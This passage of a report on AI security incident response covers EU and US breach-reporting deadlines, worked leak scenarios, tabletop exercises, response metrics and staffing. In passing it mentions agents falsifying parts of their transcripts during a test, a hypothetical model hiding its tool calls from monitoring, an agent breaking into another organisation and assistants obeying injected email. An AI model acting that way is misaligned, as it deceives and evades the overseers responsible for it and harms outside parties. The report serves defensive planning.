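Two EU laws come closer to requiring a named owner. NIS2, a cybersecurity directive, requires the management of covered organisations to approve and oversee their security measures. The AI Act will require deployers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither law requires a separate AI security function.

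### Deadlines for ordinary companies

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to nearly every organisation that handles personal data in the EU. The "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must report a breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. It doesn't have to report a breach that is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected without undue delay. A supplier that handles data on the controller's behalf must tell the controller, which then files the report. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches, so a runbook should show when someone last checked its deadlines.

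NIS2 covers mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, such as energy, transport and health. After a significant incident, they have to send three reports to the national cybersecurity response team or another authority: an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. In the early warning, the organisation has to state whether it suspects a malicious or unlawful act, but it doesn't need proof.

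Companies that sell software have had similar deadlines since 11 September 2026 under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, according to a table of reporting duties from the law firm Taylor Wessing. They must send an early warning within 24 hours if someone is actively exploiting a weakness in their product or if a severe incident affects its security. The final report is due 14 days after a fix is available for a weakness, or one month after the 72-hour notification for an incident, according to Kennedys' *Comparative overview of reporting requirements under EU data protection and cybersecurity laws*. These rules may apply to a company that sells a program with a built-in assistant.

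The AI Act's own duty to report serious incidents falls mainly on the provider of a high-risk system. The provider generally has 15 days to report, but only 10 after a death and 2 after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately. A company that builds its own high-risk system is the provider.

The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, affects these duties. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into regulated products such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* (2026) treats incident reporting as postponed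 too. However, the reporting duty is in a different chapter of the Act from the duties that White & Case describes as postponed, so a company with such a system should get legal advice before relying on the later date.

### Deadlines for frontier developers

California's SB 53 (2025) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act apply to "frontier developers", meaning those that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, or have started training one that will. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large and have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework. Renting a model doesn't make a company a frontier developer. In January 2026 the only publicly known frontier developers were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as large, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026). More developers have probably qualified since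 then by training newer models.

| Rule | What a developer has to report | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, for developers who signed it | A serious incident involving their model | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
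| SB 53, since 1 January 2026 | A critical safety incident | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

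Both states use the same narrow definition of a critical safety incident. It covers harm from a catastrophe, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers the theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model, but only if someone dies or is injured. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill confirms that legislators limited some categories to incidents that cause harm. A laboratory could therefore have its model weights stolen without having to report the theft under either law, while the EU Code would require a report within five days.

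The remaining category is a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The category excludes deception during tests designed to bring it out. The attack on Hugging Face might have qualified, because agents falsified parts of their transcripts during a test of something else, though lawyers could argue about whether this materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

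New York's reporting period starts when the developer concludes that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe it has, so the developer can't delay the deadline by postponing its conclusion. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Smaller frontier developers also have to report, but these penalties don't apply to them. In California the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to CalMatters (2025).

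Neither state requires developers to name an executive who owns the risk. A 2025 version of the bill in the New York State Senate would have required them to name senior staff responsible for compliance, but the amending bill that replaced it has no such clause. Large developers must instead give the state a main contact and two backups to receive official enquiries. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026.

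Nobody outside the authorities can yet judge how well these laws work. California's first summary of reported incidents is due on 1 January 2027, and New York's is due a year later. Both states keep the individual reports out of public records.

### An assistant leaks personal data on a Monday at 09:00

Suppose an electricity supplier in the EU has 2,000 employees and runs a support assistant on a rented model. At 09:00 on Monday 11 January 2027, the assistant starts sending customers other people's contracts, which include bank details. A customer complains, and at 11:00 a SOC analyst confirms from the logs that personal data has gone to the wrong people. The company is now aware of the breach, so its reporting deadlines run from 11:00 rather than 09:00.

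| Report | Deadline | Who must file | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 early warning, if the incident is significant | Tuesday 12 January, 11:00 | The electricity supplier | National response team or other authority |
| NIS2 notification | Thursday 14 January, 11:00 | The electricity supplier | The same authority |
| GDPR breach report | Thursday 14 January, 11:00 | The electricity supplier, as controller | Data protection authority |
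| GDPR notice, if the risk to customers is high | Without undue delay | The electricity supplier | The affected customers |
| NIS2 final report | 14 February, if the notification went in on its deadline | The electricity supplier | The same authority as the early warning |
| AI Act serious-incident report | None | Nobody, because a support assistant like this isn't a high-risk system | Nobody |

The law places these duties on the company, which has to decide who prepares each report. The CISO's staff might write the NIS2 reports and the data protection officer the GDPR report, with the general counsel approving both.

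A single misdirected address probably wouldn't be a significant incident under NIS2, but thousands of bank details could be, because the test includes considerable damage to other people. The company may not know by Tuesday morning how many customers were affected, but it would be safer to send the early warning and correct it later than to wait for a full count.

The GDPR and NIS2 also apply whether or not an attacker caused the leak. Under the GDPR, accidental disclosure is a breach, and NIS2 covers events that compromise the confidentiality of data.

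The model's supplier might have duties too. If it handles the customers' data on the company's behalf and discovers the leak first, it must tell the company. If it is a frontier developer that has signed the EU Code, its own reporting deadline may run from when it learns that its model was involved, possibly from the company.

### What changes for a frontier developer

Suppose the same leak happens at a laboratory that runs the assistant on a model it trained. The laboratory has signed the EU Code, and its model also operates in California and New York. The GDPR deadline stays the same, as do the NIS2 deadlines if the directive covers the laboratory.

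The Code may add another deadline. If the leak is a serious cybersecurity breach, the first report is due on Saturday 16 January. If it only infringes rules that protect fundamental rights, such as the right to data protection, the laboratory has until 26 January. The laboratory should prepare for the earlier date, because lawyers could spend much of the first week arguing about which category applies.

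The first report to the AI Office covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the response so far. The root cause analysis can follow. The laboratory has to send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after it is resolved. It also has to keep the relevant records for at least five years, so the person who suspends log deletion should save what the Code requires before switching deletion back on when the incident closes.

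The American deadlines don't start on Monday, because a leak of bank details isn't a critical safety incident. But suppose engineers find at 15:00 on Wednesday that the model had been hiding its tool calls from the laboratory's monitoring, and they reasonably believe this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. New York's report is then due by 15:00 on Saturday 16 January, so the laboratory needs someone who can file at a weekend. California's report is due by 28 January.

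None of these reports replaces a call to another organisation that the laboratory's agent has broken into.

### When two departments each have a report to file

A leak through an assistant can be both a security breach and an AI incident, and the department that understands one may not know the reporting deadline for the other. Filing one report doesn't usually satisfy the other duty. The RAISE Act states that its duties are in addition to those under other laws. *Incident reporting*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, explains that separate rules cover a network intrusion and the data breach that follows from it. A company has to notify the ICO of the data breach under the UK GDPR even if it has already reported the intrusion.

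Suppose the electricity supplier's AI team hears about the leak from the analyst on Monday at 11:00 and treats it as a model fault. The team looks for the cause and doesn't tell the privacy office until Wednesday at 11:00. The privacy office then has only 24 hours left to file the GDPR report, and the NIS2 early warning is already a day late. A regulator is unlikely to accept that the company became aware on Wednesday, because its staff had confirmed the leak on Monday.

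The incident commander can prevent this by calling the general counsel as soon as anyone in any department confirms that data has leaked. The incident log should show when an employee first knew of the leak, and the general counsel should work out every deadline from that time. If a later discovery starts another reporting period, as the discovery of the hidden tool calls did at the laboratory, the log should have a separate entry for it.

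Both departments should also work from one list of facts that marks each as confirmed or suspected. Otherwise the security team might report a suspected attack on Tuesday and the AI team might report a malfunction on Thursday, and the authorities may ask which is true. If the company doesn't yet know the cause, it can say so in its report. NIS2 allows for this through later reports, the EU Code calls for developers to record what information is missing, and California and New York accept amended reports.

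If the departments still disagree about whether a rule applies, the general counsel should decide before the earliest deadline. An unnecessary report takes some staff time and may prompt awkward questions, but a late one can lead to a fine. The general counsel's deputy also needs access to the reporting websites, since a 24-hour deadline can fall on a weekend, when the general counsel may be away.

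## How can an organisation tell whether its arrangement works?

A company can assign every decision and reporting deadline and still not know whether the arrangement works. The best evidence would be a comparison of incidents at organisations that place AI security differently. The surveys and company accounts that describe these placements, including the Cloud Security Alliance's survey on governance, don't include that comparison.

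Advice on where to place AI security therefore rests mostly on argument. For example, Brockway (2026), writing for the security consultancy TrustedSec, argues in *Inheriting the Receipts* that securing AI shouldn't require a new team, but gives no incident figures comparing companies that have one with those that don't.

### What a useful study would measure

Researchers would need a definition of an incident that covers both attacks and malfunctions. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. They count an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, so a study that used only this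 definition would exclude cases such as a support assistant obeying a hostile email. The agencies also define near-misses, and counting these would give researchers more events to compare.

Counting incidents can make a good team look bad. If two companies each suffer ten attacks, and one detects eight while the other detects two, the company with better detection reports four times as many incidents. Researchers could avoid this by getting permission to send the same harmless test attack to every company and timing each response.

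They would also have to allow for size, industry, budget and the number of agents that read text from outsiders. Comparing the same company before and after it creates a team isn't enough, because companies often reorganise after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway.

The study would have to be large. Suppose 10% of companies with one placement have a serious AI incident in a year, compared with 5% of those with another. The number of companies needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly:

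n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.05, n is about 430 companies per group, so a study of all four placements would need more than 1,700 companies. A study using test attacks would need fewer. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other contained the attack within an hour, about 95 companies per group would be enough. A single company cannot run such a study, but it can rehearse incidents and measure its own response.

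### The exercises behind CISA's playbook

CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), which plans for cyber threats with companies and other governments, ran two tabletop exercises in which participants talked through their response to invented AI incidents. The first, on 13 June 2024, involved more than 50 AI experts, according to Akin Gump's *CISA, JCDC, Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* (2024). Cisco's *Enhancing AI security incident response through collaborative exercises* lists OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia among the participants, along with the FBI, the NSA and several AI security firms.

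Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes a four-hour exercise in which participants practised sharing information about a simulated cybersecurity incident in a system that used AI. It reports that the exercise helped CISA and the companies work out whom to contact at each other's organisations. If organisations this large needed an exercise to find that out, a smaller company shouldn't assume that its own contact list is right.

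CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* explains that AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tried out a draft of the playbook in the second exercise. About 150 specialists took part across the two exercises. CISA published the finished AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025. It covers what companies can voluntarily tell CISA about AI incidents and weaknesses and what CISA may do with the information, so a company still needs its own runbook to stop a leak.

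CISA promised to update the playbook regularly, but it is unclear how many companies use it now. The JCDC lost more than 100 support contractors when a contract expired in July 2025, anonymous sources told Cybersecurity Dive. By May 2026 the whole agency had about 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Bacon, Walkinshaw Push Congress to Strengthen CISA Amid Rising AI Cyber Threats*. In November, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was absent from public discussion of the White House's new group on AI.

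The legal protection for sharing is also uncertain. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some liability when they share threat data with the government. It has lapsed twice, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), and its latest extension ends on 11 December 2026. Business groups want Congress to extend it to 2035.

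A company that plans to use the playbook should therefore call its CISA contact to check that someone answers, and have its general counsel confirm that the law is still in force. Newer guidance may also replace parts of the playbook. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its incident response guide for AI, with one part on attacks and possibly another on misuse and malfunctions.

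### A two-hour exercise for a mid-sized firm

A company can rehearse with far fewer than 50 experts. Suppose a lettings agency with 600 employees has an AI assistant that answers tenants' email, looks up leases and books repairs. The players are the duty incident commander, a SOC analyst, an engineer, the assistant's product manager, a lawyer and someone from communications. A facilitator from outside the product team runs the exercise, and an observer records the times.

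| Minute | What the facilitator tells the players | What they have to do | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A tenant says the assistant has emailed her another tenant's lease | Decide who is in charge and how serious it is | Each department waits for another |
| 20 | The engineer who manages the assistant's permissions is on a flight | Have someone else remove its permission to send email | Only one person can use the off switch |
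| 50 | The leak may have started three weeks ago | List the affected tenants from the real logs | The company deleted the text after two weeks, or never stored it |
| 80 | The repairs department has been trying out its own assistant, which reads the same mailbox | Find its owner and stop it | The inventory is incomplete |
| 100 | The incident is over | Give each failure an owner and a date for fixing it | Nobody has the budget or authority to fix it |

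The players should carry out the technical steps on a test copy of the assistant. Finding the right console and logging in while the observer times them is much harder than saying "IT would switch it off". If someone names a department, the facilitator should ask for a person and a phone number.

The facilitator should also replace any new fact that the company has already dealt with. If three people can remove the permission, for example, the second fact could be that the supplier's emergency number doesn't work. The company can repeat the exercise six months later with the deputies in charge.

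A daytime exercise with everyone in the same room can't test whether anyone answers the phone at 3 a.m. The company should check that with an unannounced call one night.

### Five measures and how people can game them

| Measure | Formula | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a named owner | Time a named person accepts the incident − time of the first sign | Start the clock when someone declares the incident |
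| Time to containment | Time a test shows the harmful action is blocked − time of the first sign | Count a hasty filter as containment |
| Share of AI systems in the inventory | Systems found in a fresh search that were already listed ÷ all systems found in that search | Warn departments about the search, or define "AI system" narrowly |
| Share with a tested off switch | Systems whose switch worked in a test in the past six months ÷ all known AI systems | Test the simple chatbots and skip the agents |
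| Share of past interactions that staff can reconstruct | Sampled interactions that staff fully rebuilt ÷ all interactions in the sample | Choose recent, simple conversations |

The choice of starting time can greatly change the first two results. Suppose a tenant emails a complaint at 18:00 on Saturday, an employee reads it at 09:00 on Monday, and the commander takes charge at 09:20. The time from the complaint to a named owner is 39 hours and 20 minutes, but a manager who starts the clock when the employee reads the email can report 20 minutes.

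Containment time should run until someone has checked that the action fails. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the October practices also call for confirming containment before agents resume work. Companies should report their slowest response as well as the median. If five incidents take 20, 25, 30, 35 and 600 minutes to contain, the median is 30 minutes, which doesn't reflect the 600-minute incident that probably did the most damage.

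The inventory is harder to measure because nobody knows how many systems are missing from it. Brockway says that AI systems such as browser extensions, coding tools and features inside existing software tend to be "discovered, not declared". A company can estimate the total by searching independently, for example through network records and expense claims. If the search finds 24 systems and 18 of them were already in the inventory, the inventory covers about 75% of systems (18/24). If it lists 30 systems, that suggests a total of about 40 (30 ÷ 0.75). The true total is probably higher, because both the inventory and the search could miss a system that someone uses through a personal account at home.

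Brockway also wants the inventory to list which people and agents use each system and what data leaves the company through it. An entry containing only "chatbot, marketing" improves the percentage but is little help to an incident responder.

A company can test most of its off switches and still miss the most important ones. If 38 of 40 systems have a tested switch, the share is 95%, but the two untested systems may be the agents that can pay invoices. The company should list the untested systems by name. It should also check that each switch stops every copy of a system, as OpenAI learned after the Hugging Face attack.

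For the last measure, someone outside the product team should choose past interactions at random from the whole period for which the company keeps logs. Staff then try to work out from the logs what the assistant read, what it did and who asked it to. Brockway recommends recording the person or agent behind every tool call, because a record made only at the start of a session may not show who authorised a later action. If staff succeed for 18 of 20 interactions, the result is 90%, but with such a small sample the true share could plausibly be between 68% and 99%.

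Storing more data doesn't necessarily improve this result. Mike Duffy, the US government's acting CISO, wrote of federal agencies' logs that success is "not measured by how much data we collect" but by how well agencies detect, understand and respond to attacks (Federal News Network, *‘Detect, understand, respond’ driving OMB, CISA’s latest cyber efforts*, 2026).

A company with one or two AI incidents a year has too few to measure its response times. It can get more measurements by having a tester send harmless attacks without warning the responders, which also makes the times harder to game. But good scores on all five measures don't mean attacks will fail, so the company still has to test its defences, including after each fix.

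### How many people the work takes

Suppose a company launches 40 AI systems or major changes a year, and each needs five days of security review. That takes 200 days, about one person's working year after holidays, sickness and training. But one reviewer may be too few in busy periods. If 12 launches fall in November, they need 60 days of review in a month with about 20 working days, so the company needs three reviewers that month or has to delay some launches.

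The number of launches can also rise quickly. Brockway describes a development team in which AI wrote more than 90% of the production code. If AI coding tools doubled the number of launches to 80, the reviews would take two people's time.

Being available at night takes more people than the reviews do. If each person is on call one week in six, the rota needs six people. In a team of three, each person would be on call for about 17 weeks a year, or 26 if one of them resigned. Keeping someone awake at a desk around the clock also takes about six people, because 52 weeks of 168 hours come to 8,736 hours a year, and a person who works 200 eight-hour days covers only 1,600. A team of three can't provide first response around the clock, so the SOC has to do it.

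The SOC can use the runbook to contain common incidents and leave difficult questions until morning. If it needs expert help at night, the three specialists could share a rota with three product security engineers they have trained.

| | Small firm | Mid-sized firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launches a year | 4 | 40 | 400 |
| Review days, at five each | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| People needed for reviews | A tenth of one | 1 | 10 |
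| First response at night | Outside SOC | Own or outside SOC | Own SOC |
| Expert help at night | Outside firm on contract | Rota shared with product security | Own rota of at least six |

The small firm can't justify hiring a full-time AI security specialist for 20 days of work. Many public bodies are in a similar position. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) reports that many American local governments have fewer than five dedicated security staff, which is too few to fill a six-person rota. A small organisation can instead give its outside SOC permission to switch the assistant off.

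The large firm can reduce its specialists' 2,000 days of work by sorting launches by risk. If specialists spend the full five days on each of 100 launches and product engineers spend half a day on each of the other 300, the specialists' work falls to 500 days, enough for two and a half people. The firm would still need six people for its own rota, so night cover would determine the size of the team.

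### Signs that a placement is failing

| Placement | Signs of failure | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| No special owner | Incidents pass between departments, and nobody can produce a list of the agents' accounts | Ticket histories and account records |
| Specialists inside product teams | The same weakness turns up in several products, or testing stops when a specialist leaves | Test reports from different products |
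| Dedicated team inside the security programme | Launches wait for months or skip review, and the SOC forwards every AI alert without investigating | Review queue, launch dates and alert records |
| Function outside the security programme | The SOC learns of attacks late, and the two departments keep conflicting inventories | Incident logs and both inventories |

Asking for the list of agents' accounts is a quick way to test Brockway's argument for relying on existing teams. If the people who manage access can produce the list and explain each agent's permissions, they may not need a specialist for that work. If they have never considered agents part of their job, the company has no owner for AI security, even if its policy names the CISO.

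If a specialist inside a product team reports fewer serious findings as launch dates approach, the product may have improved, or the product manager may have pressured the specialist. An outside tester can find out which by attacking the same version. The same check works for a function outside the security programme whose head is also responsible for launches.

A long queue may mean that a dedicated team has too much work rather than that it's in the wrong place. If the team can complete 40 reviews a year and receives 50, it will have 10 waiting after a year, and a new request will take about three months to reach the front. Moving the team to another department wouldn't shorten that queue. The company would have to hire someone or sort its launches by risk.

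Reorganising is more likely to help when a failure recurs after the company has provided enough people and clear authority. For example, if an AI department outside security still reports attacks to the SOC a day late, despite two exercises and a written rule, the company should consider moving the department's incident responders under the CISO.
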